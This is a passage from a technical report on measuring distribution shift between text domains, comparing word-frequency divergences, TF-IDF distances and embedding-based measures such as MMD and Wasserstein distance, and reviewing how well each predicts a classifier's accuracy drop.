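as long as most words have at least one expected occurrence. With K = 10,000 and N = 100,000, this is about 0.036 bits. With a million words per sample, it is about 0.004. A reading of 0.04 bits between book and camera reviews would therefore mean almost nothing at the smaller sample size, while at the larger size it would be clear evidence of a difference.

Real text is noisier than the formula predicts because words come in clusters. A reviewer who mentions the battery once will probably mention it again, so 100,000 words of reviews contain less independent information than 100,000 separate draws. The shop can get a more practical baseline from its own reviews by drawing two random sets of book reviews without overlap, each as large as its camera sample, computing JS between them, and repeating this a few hundred times. If the book-to-book values lie between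 0.05 and 0.06 bits and the book-to-camera value is 0.12, the domains differ in their words by more than sampling noise. Each review has to stay whole within one set, since splitting reviews word by word would break up the clusters and make the baseline too low.

The baseline matters even more when domains differ in size, because the smaller sample contributes most of the noise. The labelled review data of Ruder and colleagues range from 112 reviews for tools and hardware to 2,000 for books. Noise inflates the raw JS value for tools much more than the one for books, so ranking domains by raw JS partly ranks them by sample size. Drawing equal-sized samples from every domain removes most of this problem. Khiu and colleagues report test corpora of only about 1,000 tokens, which would leave a lot of noise in each value. Their domains included Bible translations and government documents, and differences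 that large may well be detectable despite the noise.

### Why a single text is too sparse

With a single review, this noise can bring JS close to its maximum. Consider a review with 20 different words, each with a frequency of 0.05 in the review and 0.001 in the training set. The other 98% of the training text consists of words that the review doesn't contain. JS is 0.929 bits out of a maximum of 1, although every word in the review appears in the training set.

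If the 20 words were ten times rarer in training, JS would rise only to 0.990. A review of five words with the original frequencies would score 0.977, nearly as high as the review with the rarer words, because it is short. A high JS for a single text can therefore result from either unfamiliar words or brevity. Cross-entropy separates the two better because it averages only over the words in the review. It is 10.0 bits per word for the familiar words, whether the review has five or 20, and 13.3 bits for the rare ones.

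Chang and colleagues compared JS and cross-entropy on individual texts and found, as expected, that cross-entropy predicted accuracy better. Across Amazon product categories, its error was 71% of the error from assuming no change, compared with 98% for JS. Cross-entropy also did better than JS on their other two datasets, but there it was only slightly better than assuming no change.

Ruder and colleagues ran into the same problem when selecting training data. For each of 25 product categories, they chose 1,600 reviews to train a sentiment classifier. Choosing the individual reviews with the lowest JS from the target gave an average accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 80.2% for random selection. A plausible reason is that the longest reviews get the lowest JS values but aren't necessarily the most useful. When they instead drew random groups of 20 reviews, computed JS for each group as a whole,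 and kept the closest groups, average accuracy was 81.1%. On a collection made up mostly of tweets, however, choosing single texts beat random selection by about one point.

Because word counts are sparse, near-zero silhouette scores are also only weak evidence that datasets overlap. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues computed the scores from distances between single texts, 200 per dataset. With JS, the averages were +0.02 for sentiment, −0.06 for finding names and −0.09 for part-of-speech tagging. A silhouette score depends on the relative difference between two average distances. If sparse counts put every distance between 0.95 and 1, no score could be further from zero than 0.05, however distinct the domains were.

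### TF-IDF vectors

TF-IDF is short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its simplest form, the weight of word w in a document is

TF-IDF(w) = count of w in the document × ln(N / df(w))

where N is the number of documents in some reference collection and df(w) is the number of those documents that contain w. A word that occurs in every document has a weight of ln 1 = 0.

Suppose the reference collection is 100 source reviews, and "good" occurs in 80 of them, "plot" in 10 and "battery" in 5. The weights are ln(100/80) = 0.22 for "good", ln(100/10) = 2.30 for "plot" and ln(100/5) = 3.00 for "battery".

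The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they share no word, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. On raw counts, "good plot" and "good battery" share one word of two, and their similarity is

1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

With TF-IDF, the shared word contributes 0.22² = 0.05 to the dot product, while the lengths of 2.31 and 3.00 come almost entirely from "plot" and "battery". The similarity is

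0.05 / (2.31 × 3.00) = 0.007

Both phrases are favourable, and a sentiment classifier would probably rely on the same word in each. TF-IDF gives that word hardly any weight, so the distance between the two phrases is close to the maximum.

The opposite case is just as awkward. If "bad" occurs in 20 of the 100 reviews, its weight is 1.61, and "good battery" and "bad battery" have a TF-IDF similarity of 0.88. Their sentiment is opposite, and the distance between them is small. (On raw counts, this pair also scores 0.5.)

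TF-IDF was designed to bring out what a document is about, so distances between TF-IDF vectors mostly reflect topic. They should be most useful when a model's errors also depend on topic. A sentiment classifier that relies on "good" and "bad" could lose little accuracy when moved from book reviews to camera reviews, despite a large TF-IDF distance between them.

### Choices that change a TF-IDF distance

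One such choice is which collection to use for the document counts. If the counts come only from source reviews, a word such as "aperture" may occur in none of them. The formula would then divide by zero, so software normally ignores words outside the vocabulary it has counted. This reduces the camera review "good aperture" to "good", and its similarity to a book review that says only "good" becomes 1, compared with 0.71 on raw counts. Ignoring these words removes those that most clearly mark the new domain, so the distance comes out too small.

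Counting document frequencies over source and target together keeps "aperture", but it changes the other weights. If "battery" occurs in 5 of 100 book reviews and 60 of 100 camera reviews, its weight falls from ln(100/5) = 3.00 to ln(200/65) = 1.12. The word loses influence because the target uses it often. The weights also change with every new target, so distances to two targets are on different scales. Using a fixed outside collection large enough to contain both kinds of text avoids both problems, but someone has to find one that suits the domains.

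The similarity also depends on the exact weighting formula. By default, the Python library scikit-learn adds 1 to both N and df(w), and then adds 1 to the logarithm so that no word has a weight of zero. This raises the similarity of "good plot" and "good battery" from 0.007 to 0.108, although "good" still has the lowest weight of the three words.

A user can measure the distance between two datasets by averaging the TF-IDF vectors in each and comparing the two averages, or by comparing every source document with every target document and averaging the distances. The two methods can give very different results. For example, if a dataset contains only the documents "good plot" and "good battery" and is compared with an exact copy of itself, the average vectors are identical, so the cosine distance between them is 0. But two of the four document pairs match perfectly and the other two have a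 similarity of 0.007, so the mean pairwise distance is about 0.5. The pairwise mean includes the variety within each dataset, so it can't be interpreted without the pairwise mean for two samples from the same domain.

Averaging the TF-IDF vectors in each dataset before computing the distance loses information about which words occur together. For example, a dataset with the reviews "good plot" and "bad battery" has the same average vector as one with "bad plot" and "good battery".

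The last choice is between cosine and other distances. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, depends on document length. On raw counts, "good plot" is 1.41 away from "good battery" and also 1.41 away from "good plot good plot", which only repeats it. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes the effect of document length, and Euclidean distance then ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance.

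*Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2021) measured how much these details matter for document classification. Its classifier gave each test document the most common label among its nearest training documents, so any fault in the distance led directly to errors. The table shows error rates in percent for TF-IDF vectors on two of the paper's eight datasets.

| Rescaling | Distance | Amazon reviews | Newsgroup posts |
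|---|---|---|---|
| None | Euclidean | 41.2 | 60.0 |
| Entries sum to 1 | Euclidean | 41.9 | 45.6 |
| Euclidean length 1 | Euclidean (equivalent to cosine) | 11.1 | 31.6 |
| Entries sum to 1 | Sum of absolute differences | 8.0 | 25.9 |

The vectors contain the same information in all four rows, yet the error on Amazon reviews varies by a factor of five. Rescaling helps little on that dataset if the distance doesn't match it. When entries sum to 1, a document with many different words has a short Euclidean length, so it looks fairly close to every other document. The best combination, in the last row, had the lowest error on all eight datasets. When applied to plain word frequencies, this combination gives twice the total variation distance. In the four-word example, the absolute differences sum to 0.6, so the total variation distance is 0.3. Sato and colleagues add that many papers don't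 state which rescaling they used.

Sato and colleagues also tested word mover's distance, which is meant to recognise related words. It is the least total movement needed to turn one document's words into the other's, where moving "happy" to "ecstatic" adds little because their word embeddings are close. An influential earlier study had reported that it cut errors by 60% compared with word counts. Sato and colleagues found that most of this gain came from rescaling, which the earlier study had applied to its own method but not to the baselines. When all methods were suitably rescaled, TF-IDF had lower error than word mover's distance on five of the eight datasets. Combining the two gave the lowest error, about 6% less than TF-IDF alone.

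### Evidence that TF-IDF distance predicts accuracy loss

There is very little direct evidence on whether TF-IDF distances predict accuracy loss. Chang and colleagues cite three earlier works for drift metrics based on token frequencies or TF-IDF vectors, but do not test a TF-IDF distance. In one of these works, Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues mention TF-IDF features in their survey, but none of the 12 measures in their experiment is a TF-IDF distance. In another, Sato and colleagues test whether a distance finds documents with the same label, but do not apply a trained model to a new domain. The third is Jesper Bäck's 2019 master's thesis at Linköping University, *Domain similarity metrics for predicting transfer learning performance*. Its title matches the question, but even a clear result from one thesis would need repeating on other tasks and models.

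Ruder and colleagues used TF-IDF only to prepare the input of their sentiment classifier. To choose training data, they measured domain similarity with JS over plain word frequencies, among other methods. Taking all training reviews from the category with the lowest JS gave an average accuracy of 81.0%, against 80.2% for random selection. This suggests that word frequencies carry some information about which domains suit each other, but they didn't test whether TF-IDF weighting would make the measure more or less informative.

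Their study offers some evidence on whether topic is the right thing to measure. Five annotators looked at category names and sample reviews and picked the most similar category for each target. Training on the annotators' choices gave only 76.1% accuracy. The worst case was music, where the human choice gave 50.1% and random selection gave 73.4%. Ruder and colleagues explain this by noting that the musical instruments category is close to music in subject but has completely different sentiment words.

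The music result may owe more to label shift than to sentiment words. The musical instruments category has only 284 favourable and 48 unfavourable reviews. A classifier trained on so few, mostly favourable reviews might label almost everything favourable, which would score about 50% on the evenly split music reviews.

Ruder and colleagues found better support for the same point when they tried selecting training data with topic distributions, which record how much of a text belongs to each of several automatically discovered topics. These had worked for part-of-speech tagging in earlier research but were not effective for sentiment analysis. *Learning to select data for transfer learning* summarises similar evidence from learned similarity measures. A measure learned for tagging also worked for parsing, a related task, but measures did not transfer between parsing and sentiment analysis.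 If similarity means something different for each task, a fixed TF-IDF distance can't suit all of them equally well.

The shop could still compute a TF-IDF distance for its camera reviews with very little effort, but computing JS as well would be sensible because it has fewer settings to get wrong and a longer record of tests against real accuracy drops.

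## How are distances between embeddings computed?

Embeddings can capture similarities in meaning that word counts miss. But each text becomes a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, and there are many ways to compare two sets of such points, some of which miss differences that others detect.

### From token vectors to one vector per text

DistilBERT splits a review into tokens and assigns each token a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer of the model recalculates these vectors from the surrounding tokens, so "good" has a different vector in "not good" than in "very good". Mean pooling averages the token vectors into one vector for the whole review. For example, the two-dimensional token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) average to (0.67, 0.67). Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues mean-pooled the token vectors from DistilBERT's final layer. Pooling dilutes short passages, so a ten-word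 complaint in a 200-word review makes up only a twentieth of the average.

The distance also depends on which layer the embeddings come from. A distance computed from a lower layer may reflect irrelevant features, such as the tags Elsahar and Gallé added, that the upper layers discard.

A bigger choice is whether to compute the embeddings with a pretrained encoder or with the classifier itself. A pretrained encoder has learned from general text and has not been trained on the classifier's task. Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, gives BERT as an example of a pretrained model that can convert texts to vectors. The shop could do this without access to its classifier, so the resulting distances are model-agnostic.

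Fine-tuning, or training the encoder further on labelled book reviews, changes the vectors. "Good plot" and "good battery" may move closer together and "bad battery" further away, because the classifier is trained to separate praise from complaints. Distances between fine-tuned embeddings should therefore respond less to changes of topic that don't affect the task. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (2021) pursues this idea with a low-dimensional embedding suited to the classification task. The detector is designed to detect only drift that affects classification performance, and the paper reports better results than earlier unsupervised detectors on nine benchmark datasets.

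Fine-tuning can also remove information that matters in the new domain. If "grainy" didn't help classify the book reviews used for training, the fine-tuned embeddings may no longer distinguish it from other adjectives. Camera reviews that use the word would then appear close to the training data, even though the classifier misclassifies them.

### Mean pairwise cosine distance

As with TF-IDF vectors, one way to compare two sets of embeddings is to average the cosine similarity over all source-target pairs. If u₁ … uₙ are the source embeddings and v₁ … vₘ the target embeddings, all rescaled to length 1, the cosine similarity of a pair is its dot product. The average over all pairs is

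(1 / nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ = (mean of the uᵢ) · (mean of the vⱼ)

because a dot product of sums is the sum of the dot products. With 1,000 texts on each side, the million pairwise similarities give the same result as a single dot product of two averages.

Suppose half of the source texts are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), and all target texts are at (0.707, 0.707). The mean source vector is (0.5, 0.5), so its similarity to the target is 0.5 × 0.707 + 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.707, and the distance is 0.293. The source's mean distance from itself is larger, at 0.5, even though the source and target share no points. Much as in the TF-IDF example, this is because half of the pairs of source texts are identical and half are at right angles.

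This happens because the source texts point in different directions, which makes their mean vector shorter. A varied dataset therefore tends to be farther from every dataset, including itself. The measure ignores how the texts are spread out, except through this effect on the mean. For example, a dataset with 85.4% of its texts at (0.707, 0.707) and 14.6% at (-0.707, -0.707) also has a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so it and the source are equally far from any third dataset.

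This could be one reason Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found almost no correlation between cosine distance and performance drop on two of their three tasks. Another, which they suggest in their survey, is that distances between points tend to become nearly equal in spaces with many dimensions. Neither explanation is proven.

A simple correction is to subtract the average distances within each dataset:

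2 × d(source, target) − d(source, source) − d(target, target)

In the example, the corrected distance is 2 × 0.293 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.086. It equals the squared straight-line distance between the two mean unit vectors, so it is zero when the source is compared with itself. Recomputing the weak correlations with this correction would be one way to test the first explanation.

### Centroids, Fréchet distance and CORAL

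The centroid of a dataset is the average of its embeddings, and the centroid distance is usually the straight-line distance between two centroids. In the example it is √0.086 = 0.293 (the match with the cosine distance is a coincidence). The cosine distance between the centroids would be 0 because both centroids point in the same direction.

Centroid distance only detects a change in the average embedding. If half the source embeddings are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while half the target embeddings are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), both centroids are at (0.5, 0.5) and the distance is zero.

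The Fréchet distance also uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. With μ for the centroids, its square is

‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2 × (Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the original example, the target has no spread and Σ_S has a trace of 0.5, so the squared distance is 0.086 + 0.5 = 0.586 and the distance is 0.765. Most of it comes from the difference in spread.

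*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftLens, a system that uses means and covariances. It fits one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to a classifier's own embeddings of the training data and another to each new batch. It also fits one for each predicted label, so it can detect a change in the complaints even if the favourable reviews stay the same.

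CORAL (correlation alignment) compares only the covariances. It sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two covariance matrices and divides by 4d², where d is the number of dimensions. In the example, this gives 0.25 / 16 = 0.016. If a standard header moved every embedding by the same amount, CORAL would stay at zero while the centroid distance rose.

Two datasets can also have the same mean and covariance but different shapes. Suppose, on a single dimension, half of the source texts are at −1 and half at 1, while three-quarters of the target texts are at 0 and an eighth each at −2 and 2. Both datasets have mean 0 and variance 1, so all three distances are zero, although the datasets share no points. Central moment discrepancy, another measure in the survey by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, adds higher moments such as skewness. Here it would be above zero only if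 it included the fourth moment, which is 1 for the source and 4 for the target.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences in shape as well. It replaces cosine similarity with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two embeddings are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is

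average k within source + average k within target − 2 × average k between source and target

This has the same form as the corrected cosine distance, which is the squared MMD with the dot product of unit vectors as its kernel.

With σ = 1, the squared MMD in the two-dimensional example is 0.684 + 1 − 2 × 0.746 = 0.192. In the one-dimensional example, where the means and variances match, it is 0.148. With enough data, a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, but how much data it needs depends heavily on σ.

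If σ is 10 in the two-dimensional example, every similarity is close to 1 and the squared MMD falls to 0.0009. At such large widths, MMD measures little more than the distance between centroids. If σ is 0.05, only near-identical embeddings count as similar. The squared MMD rises to 1.5, but only because the example contains many exact copies. Real reviews are rarely copies of each other, so with a width this small relative to the distances between their embeddings, the estimated MMD could be close to zero for every pair of domains.

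Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues tried four kernels with their software's default width of 0.05. With the Gaussian kernel, their silhouette scores were all within 0.003 of zero, as one would expect if nearly all texts looked equally dissimilar. The kernel must still have kept some information, because its MMD correlated moderately with performance drop on sentiment. A common alternative to a fixed default is to set the width to the median distance between texts. This adapts the width to the encoder, but recalculating it for each target puts the resulting distances on different scales.

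### Wasserstein distance and nearest neighbours

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the source points have to move to match the target points. In the two-dimensional example, every source text has to move 0.765 to reach (0.707, 0.707), so the Wasserstein distance is 0.765. In the one-dimensional example, it is 1. Each point here is a whole text, whereas word mover's distance applies the same idea to the words in two documents.

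The last measure looks for the training texts nearest to each target text. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, define the distance of an input as the average distance from its embedding to its K nearest training embeddings:

AD = (1 / K) × Σₖ ‖f − n⁽ᵏ⁾‖

Here f is the input's embedding and n⁽ᵏ⁾ is its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. They used K = 25 and worked with images, but the formula applies equally to text. They set the threshold so that 99% of the source validation inputs fall below it. If 12% of the camera reviews were above such a threshold, compared with 1% of book reviews, the shop would know roughly how many camera reviews lie outside the range of the training data.

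This measure scores each text, so it can identify the unusual ones. But it detects only target texts far from the training data. If sarcastic reviews rise from 20% to 50% of all reviews and each has close neighbours in the training set, the distances barely change, even though the classifier makes more mistakes. MMD and Wasserstein distance would detect that change in proportions.

The table collects the results for the two-dimensional example, assuming large samples.

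| Measure | Source to target | Source to itself | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.293 | 0.5 | Changes in the mean unit vector |
| Centroid distance | 0.293 | 0 | Changes in the mean |
| Fréchet distance | 0.765 | 0 | Changes in the mean or covariance |
| CORAL | 0.016 | 0 | Changes in covariance |
| Squared MMD (Gaussian, σ = 1) | 0.192 | 0 | Any change, but best at the scale of σ |
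| Wasserstein distance | 0.765 | 0 | Any change |
| Distance to nearest training texts | 0.765 | 0 | Target texts far from the training data |

A method that needs less computation reuses the formulas for word counts. It groups the source embeddings with k-means, a clustering algorithm, assigns each target text to the nearest cluster, and compares the shares of source and target texts in each cluster. If three clusters hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the source texts and 50%, 10% and 40% of the target texts, the JS divergence is 0.062 bits. The method uses clusters instead of a regular grid because even two bins per dimension would make 2⁷⁶⁸ cells. It can't detect movement within a cluster, and it assigns every target text to a cluster, even a text that resembles nothing in the source.

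### Sample size and encoder

Embedding distances have sampling noise too. The expected squared centroid distance between two samples of n texts from the same domain is 2 × Tr(Σ) / n. For the source in the example, this makes the typical distance about 0.1 with 100 texts per sample and 0.01 with 10,000.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes more data than estimating a mean, because in 768 dimensions the matrix has 295,296 separate entries. Greco and colleagues point out that the matrix has full rank only if there are at least as many linearly independent vectors as dimensions, and that otherwise the distance calculation can produce complex numbers. To fit separate Gaussians to favourable and unfavourable reviews, the shop would need at least 1,536 reviews in every batch. DriftLens avoids this by first reducing the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions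 in which the data vary most, but it then can't detect changes in the discarded directions.

Sampling noise can inflate Wasserstein distance even more. In many dimensions, even when two samples come from the same domain, each text is some distance from its nearest counterpart in the other sample, and this gap shrinks slowly as the samples grow. In ten dimensions, halving it can take about a thousand times as many texts. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues computed MMD, Wasserstein distance and CORAL from random samples of 1,000 sentences and averaged three runs. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it can't remove the upward bias in Wasserstein distance and CORAL, because noise raises both in every run.

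The usual estimator of squared MMD leaves out comparisons of a text with itself, so chance differences average out to zero and single estimates can be slightly negative. For the other measures, the shop can use the same book-to-book baseline as for JS.

Distances from different encoders aren't comparable. If one encoder's vectors are identical to another's but ten times longer, centroid, Fréchet and Wasserstein distances are ten times larger, CORAL is 10,000 times larger, and cosine distance stays the same. Real encoders also differ in which texts they place close together, so they may rank the same domains differently. A new version of the same encoder can also shift the vectors, so the shop would have to embed its old book reviews again after an update, or it might mistake the update for drift.

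### Studies of drift detection

Several studies have tested whether embedding distances can detect that a set of texts has changed, usually by turning the distance into a hypothesis test. One such test pools the source and target texts, repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance each time. If only 2 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.002, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

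A simpler method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, compares the two datasets one dimension at a time and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With 768 dimensions, some gaps will look large by chance, so the experimenter divides the significance threshold by 768, from 0.05 to 0.000065. The test can't detect changes in how dimensions vary together. For example, if half the source points are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while half the target points are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), each dimension is half zeros and half ones in both datasets, so the test finds no difference.

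*Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings* (Feldhans, Wilke et al., 2021) compared such tests on Amazon movie reviews and on tweets about the 2020 US election. The kernel two-sample test, which uses MMD, and least-squares density difference (LSDD) did better than KS tests. LSDD estimates the difference between two probability densities without first estimating each one. Both methods compare all dimensions together, which may explain their advantage. The detectors also worked better on embeddings with fewer dimensions, as one would expect if sampling noise was limiting them.

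The advantage over KS may matter less in other settings. *Investigation of Drift Detection for Clinical Text Classification* (2023) found that both MMD and KS detected changes in drug reviews using a limited number of texts, and proposed a sub-sampling method to make detection more stable.

False alarms are also a problem. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) compares a training set of 15,000 news articles, none about sports, with test sets of 5,000 articles in which the share of sports ranges from 0% to 100%. Each comparison was repeated five times. The table gives the average p-values for compressed TF-IDF vectors and for Doc2Vec, an older neural embedding.

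| Share of sports | TF-IDF, KS | TF-IDF, MMD | Doc2Vec, KS | Doc2Vec, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 25% or more | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 0% sports, the test articles come from the same categories as the training set, so p-values should average about 0.5 or higher. All four are far below that, and MMD on TF-IDF vectors falsely detects drift. A plausible cause is that Sodar and Sekseria fitted the embedding methods to the training articles, which could make those articles look different from any new ones. Comparing the test sets with held-out articles would avoid this. The experiment is small and uses one dataset, but the same mistake would be easy to make in practice.

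### Detecting drift is not predicting its cost

The same p-values also show why detecting drift isn't enough to predict accuracy loss. They are all 0.00 from 25% sports upwards, so they can't distinguish a test set with 25% sports articles from one with only sports articles. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be without drift, and for a given amount of drift it falls as the sample grows. In the centroid example, a true shift of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from noise with 100 texts and easy to detect with 10,000, but the classifier's accuracy would be the same in both cases.

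A distance that tracks the amount of drift is more informative than a yes-or-no test. Greco and colleagues report that DriftLens beat earlier detectors in 15 of 17 use cases, covering text, images and audio, and that its drift curves correlated at 0.85 or higher with the actual drift. But large drift can still reduce accuracy only slightly, for example when most of the new texts are easy.

Roschewitz and Glocker similarly distinguish recognising unusual inputs from estimating performance on them. To estimate accuracy, they count every input beyond their distance threshold as an error and use another method, such as the model's confidence, for the rest. This improved the estimates on most of their 13 image tasks. Counting all distant inputs as errors is a strong assumption, and for text it would fail whenever a classifier handles an unfamiliar topic well.

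*EML4U Final Presentation* (2022), the closing slides of a publicly funded project, describes work by Feldhans and colleagues with Semalytix, a company that analyses what patients write online. Semalytix wanted to know whether a medical sentiment model would perform as well on new sources of text, without having to label any of that text. The team compared about 37,000 sentences from the training corpus with between 11,000 and 25,000 from each of five new sources. KS and LSDD detected drift in all five, so the results couldn't help the company choose between them. Without labels, nobody could tell whether the model had lost accuracy on all of the sources, some or none.

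The team then clustered the training sentences by their embeddings and compared each cluster with its nearest neighbours in the new source. These local distances varied much more, and the tests detected drift in some regions but not in others. The distances for whole datasets correlated strongly with a Jensen-Shannon distance between plain word counts. The team thought this might be because sentiment depends on certain words. Five sources and one model are too few to generalise from, but here the embeddings seem to have added little beyond what word counts would have shown.

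## Which distances track the accuracy drop across many pairs of domains?

Some of the simplest distances track accuracy drops best. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 distances on three tasks and found that the JS divergence between word frequencies had the highest average correlation with the drop, ahead of every embedding distance. But the correlations were moderate, a different distance came first on each task, and each task had only five to eight domains. Researchers had found much higher correlations ten years earlier, under easier conditions.

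### Early studies, 2010 to 2012

Van Asch and Daelemans (2010), in *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, studied part-of-speech taggers. They used books and periodicals from the British National Corpus, which its annotators had sorted into nine subject areas such as arts, commerce and applied science. This gave 72 ordered pairs of domains. They trained three taggers on each area. The simplest gave each word its most frequent tag in the training text, and each unseen word the most frequent tag overall. The other two used machine-learning methods that were standard at the time.

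Rényi divergence with α = 0.99 did best of the six word-frequency distances tested. With its sign reversed so that higher values meant more similar text, it correlated with accuracy at 0.91 for the simplest tagger and 0.93 for the other two.

They also fitted a regression line to compute a 95% prediction interval for each pair. The accuracy of their best tagger ranged over 4.93 points, while its intervals were 1.59 points wide on average, so they concluded that the line made predictions three times better. A fairer baseline is to always guess the average accuracy. That would need an interval about 4.3 points wide, so the improvement is still nearly as large.

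Three features of the experiment made the task easier than the shop's. The line for each pair was fitted to the other 71 pairs, 15 of which required labels from the target domain. Automatic taggers produced the corpus's tags, so the labelling rules were the same in every domain and the shift was close to purely covariate. Van Asch and Daelemans call their experiments artificial because of these tags. Finally, the outcome was raw accuracy, which depends partly on how good the tested tagger was in its own domain.

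Rényi divergence may have done well because it was mostly counting missing words. The values in their plots run from about 6 bits to more than 20. Ordinary differences in frequency can't produce 20 bits, since the typical word would have to be about a million times rarer in one domain than in the other. Words that occur in only one domain can. At α = 0.99, if a share m of one domain's text consists of words missing from the other, those words alone add about

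−100 × log₂(1 − m) bits

This is 7 bits if 5% of the text is unseen words and 20 bits if 13% is. Van Asch and Daelemans don't mention smoothing their counts. If they didn't, their best distance was close to an unseen-word rate, which unsurprisingly predicts the accuracy of a tagger that gives every unseen word the same tag.

But they warn that the linear fit doesn't hold for every algorithm. When a tagger learns too little from its training text, the prediction intervals can be as wide as the whole range of accuracies.

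*Effective Measures of Domain Similarity for Parsing* (Plank and van Noord, 2011) used distances to choose training data for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. For each of 22 test articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, it ranked the other articles by distance and trained the parser on the closest ones. With about 300 training sentences, random selection gave 70.6% accuracy and JS over word frequencies gave 74.1%. With 9,600 sentences, the advantage of JS shrank to one point.

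JS and the sum of absolute differences did best overall, while Rényi divergence did worst, the reverse of its result in tagging. Single articles share few words, so a measure that mostly counts missing words may not distinguish well between them.

The distances often disagreed about which articles were closest. JS over word frequencies and JS over topic distributions had only 42% of their chosen articles in common, but parsers trained on the two selections were about equally accurate. Quite different rankings can therefore be equally useful for choosing training data. Plank and van Noord weren't trying to predict how many points a parser would lose on a new domain, and these results don't show it.

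The survey by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues describes two results from 2012 on sentiment analysis. Remus found JS effective for selecting training data. Ponomareva and Thelwall found it effective for predicting the drop in a classifier's performance, and argued that predicting the drop is more appropriate than predicting raw performance.

The best distance varies by task, so users need a way to choose one. *An analytical approach to similarity measure selection* investigates one criterion, the strength of the linear correlation between similarity and accuracy. Applying it requires accuracies from several labelled domains. If a user tries many distances on only a few domains, the highest correlation found will tend to overstate how well that distance correlates with accuracy on new domains.

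### Twelve distances on three tasks

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on each domain and tested it on every other domain for the same task. The tagging domains were five kinds of web text and three other collections. The domains for named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and so on) were a news dataset, a Twitter dataset and six types of text from a larger collection, including broadcasts and telephone calls. The sentiment domains were reviews of clothing, baby products, books, cameras and films. They count 130 pairs, although eight, eight and five domains give 56 + 56 + 20 = 132 ordered pairs.

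The table shows how nine of their 12 distances correlated with the drop in F-score. Vocabulary overlap measures similarity, so its correlation should be negative if it tracks the drop.

| Distance | Tagging | Entity recognition | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
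| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| CORAL | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the accuracy drop that a straight line accounts for. That share is about half for a correlation of 0.7 and about a sixth for 0.4.

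Forecast error falls by less than these shares. Compared with always guessing the average drop, a line fitted to a distance that has a correlation of 0.7 with the drop reduces the typical error by 29%, and a correlation of 0.4 reduces it by only 8%. The sentiment drops have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so predictions from JS would still typically be off by 3 or 4 points.

A correlation can also be converted into the probability that, of two randomly chosen pairs of domains, the more distant pair has the larger accuracy drop. If distances and drops are jointly normal, this probability is about 75% at a correlation of 0.7 and 63% at 0.4, compared with 50% when there is no correlation.

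Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues conclude in their results section that no single measure is best across all tasks. This fits the numbers better than the claim in their introduction that what they call higher-order measures, which include PAD, MMD and CORAL, are superior. PAD came first in tagging, 0.04 ahead of vocabulary overlap. MMD came first in entity recognition, 0.01 ahead of JS and CORAL. On sentiment, the best higher-order measure was 0.09 behind Rényi divergence.

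The choice of kernel changed MMD's results by more than these gaps. For entity recognition, the rational quadratic kernel gave 0.495 and the Gaussian kernel 0.221. For tagging, the rational quadratic kernel gave 0.248 and the Gaussian kernel 0.402. The best kernel on one task was therefore a poor choice for the other, and the shop has no way to pick a kernel without labelled domains.

JS and vocabulary overlap were more consistent. JS had the highest average correlation over the three tasks, at 0.53. Vocabulary overlap's weakest correlation on any task was 0.437 in absolute value, which was higher than the weakest for any other measure. PAD was close behind on both counts. Its correlation was 0.07 higher than that of JS on tagging, 0.06 lower on entity recognition and 0.17 lower on sentiment. But PAD takes more work, as Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used DistilBERT as the domain classifier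 and tried eight combinations of settings for each pair.

They recommend JS as a strong baseline and PAD when there are enough examples to train its domain classifier. They call cosine distance unreliable. I would start with JS, since PAD's advantage on one task hardly justifies the extra training. The result for cosine distance applies only to the pairwise average, so other ways of comparing embeddings by angle might do better.

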